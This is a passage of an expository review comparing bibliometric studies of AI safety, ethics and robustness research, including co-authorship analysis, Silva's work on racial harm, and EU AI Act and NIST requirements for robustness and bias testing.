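Researchers can also connect two fields by working together, even if their papers never discuss the divide. Roytburg and Miller measured this with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected and labelled papers in three steps:

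1. Keep every paper that matches at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
2. Ask a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the paper's main contribution is in either field, and discard it if not.
3. Label the paper "safety" if it matches only safety keywords, "ethics" if it matches only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matches both.

This left 6,442 papers, of which 609 were mixed. The language model was necessary because keywords alone were a poor filter. In a test on unrelated papers, the safety keywords matched 41% and the ethics keywords 56%. Two people reviewed 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. But the final labels still depend on keywords, so an ethics paper that mentions "interpretability" is labelled mixed.

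Authors were labelled in the same way, based on all their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The network had 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, so the figure would have been about 50% if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

The headline figure, however, seems not to treat mixed authors as a separate group, though there were 2,328 of them, 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within their own field. At those rates, every 100 collaborations across the fields would correspond to about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within a field would then be 491/591, or 83.1%, without counting a third category. The calculation therefore appears either to exclude mixed authors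 or to assign them to one field. Excluding them would remove the people most likely to connect the fields.

Their evidence that the fields are far apart in the wider network is also weaker than it appears, because ethics authors are thinly connected to one another as well as to safety authors. Of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors and 23.6% for pairs of safety authors.

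Roytburg and Miller also warn that the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled field labels, the figure was 86.4%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network. Their finding that researchers prefer co-authors from their own field is better supported.

### "AI safety" and "robustness" are different sets

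Both studies compare safety with ethics, so neither directly measures how robustness relates to responsible AI. Safety includes much besides robustness, such as research on deceptive models, power-seeking and catastrophic misuse. Some robustness research, such as making a bird classifier ignore backgrounds, has little to do with controlling highly capable systems.

The studies also classify the terms differently. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "distributional shift", while their ethics keywords include "responsible AI". Their method would therefore tend to label a paper on accuracy under distributional shift as safety and a paper on algorithmic fairness under distributional shift as mixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" for safety and ethics together.

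Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, divides robustness research by the type of system studied. Silva classifies work on the adversarial robustness of narrow vision models as reliability, a category separate from both safety and ethics, but classifies the same kind of work on language models or agents as safety. This rule prevents ordinary improvements in reliability from counting as progress on safety.

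The choice of definition makes a large difference. Silva compared the two classifications on papers that appeared in both datasets. The table shows how Silva's initial screening classified the papers that Roytburg and Miller's language model had labeled as safety or ethics.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
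| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The two studies largely agree on what counts as ethics research, but fewer than a third of the papers in one study's safety category were also in the other's. A finding about "AI safety" may therefore not apply to robustness.

### Racial harm in safety research

Silva mainly asks whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. The paper draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. Silva argues that a field can't make people safe in general while it leaves anti-Black racism unaddressed.

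The data were the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. One language model sorted them into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Another then examined the safety and ethics candidates in more detail and confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities, compared with 77 of the ethics papers that did.

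Silva also looked at the words researchers use for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Even papers on harm caused by safety measures, such as the detoxification methods discussed earlier, usually used the vocabulary of ethics.

Part of the contrast follows from Silva's definitions. Silva classifies papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. A paper about racist chatbot answers would therefore usually count as ethics, which lowers the number of safety papers that mention race. Silva acknowledges this and relies partly on the vocabulary result, which doesn't depend on this classification.

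That result has a different gap, because the second model coded race only in papers from the safety and ethics classes. A paper testing whether a vision model was robust across skin tones would not appear among the 254 if the first model classed it as reliability. The study is informative about safety research on advanced models, but it can't show how often robustness research on narrow models deals with race.

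Silva's figures also help test the claim that the agendas compete. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics grew from 4.6% (318 of 6,946) to 6.0% (1,213 of 20,160). Safety research did not displace ethics research at these conferences as a whole, although ethics' share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025 at the seven general machine-learning and language conferences. Safety may still have drawn funding or political attention away from ethics, which a count of papers can't measure.

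### What regulators ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both treat robustness and bias as separate duties. The NIST framework is voluntary, but the AI Act is law, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit.

| | Robustness | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results generalize beyond the conditions of its development. Evaluate security and resilience separately. | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results. |
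| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies (Article 15). Protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. | Examine the data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (Article 10). Take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. |

Neither document sets a minimum level of robustness or specifies a fairness measure, such as equalized odds or demographic parity. Developers have to choose the measures and justify them, with help from technical standards where these exist.

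Researchers and regulators don't separate the two agendas completely. In its discussion of robustness, NIST asks that a system in an unexpected setting minimize potential harm to people as well as keep working. The AI Act's article on robustness requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Hashimoto and colleagues studied a similar feedback loop, in which users leave a service that works badly for them.

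The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

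The amendment also makes some bias testing easier. Developers need to know which groups people belong to in order to measure gaps between groups or train with group DRO, but EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as race and health. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and under safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for certain such processing.

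A developer who treats the two duties as separate checklists could miss an important failure. Suppose a company tests robustness by measuring average accuracy in several hospital units but tests for bias in only one. The intensive-care model described earlier could pass both tests, because its fairness correction narrowed the accuracy gap between age groups in the general units and widened it only in the cardiac units.

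The AI Act gives developers some reason to look for this kind of failure. Article 10 requires data suited to the people and setting the system is intended for, and Article 13 requires instructions that report performance for specific groups where appropriate. To find the failure in the cardiac units before doctors there relied on the model, the company would also have to measure results for each age group in those units.
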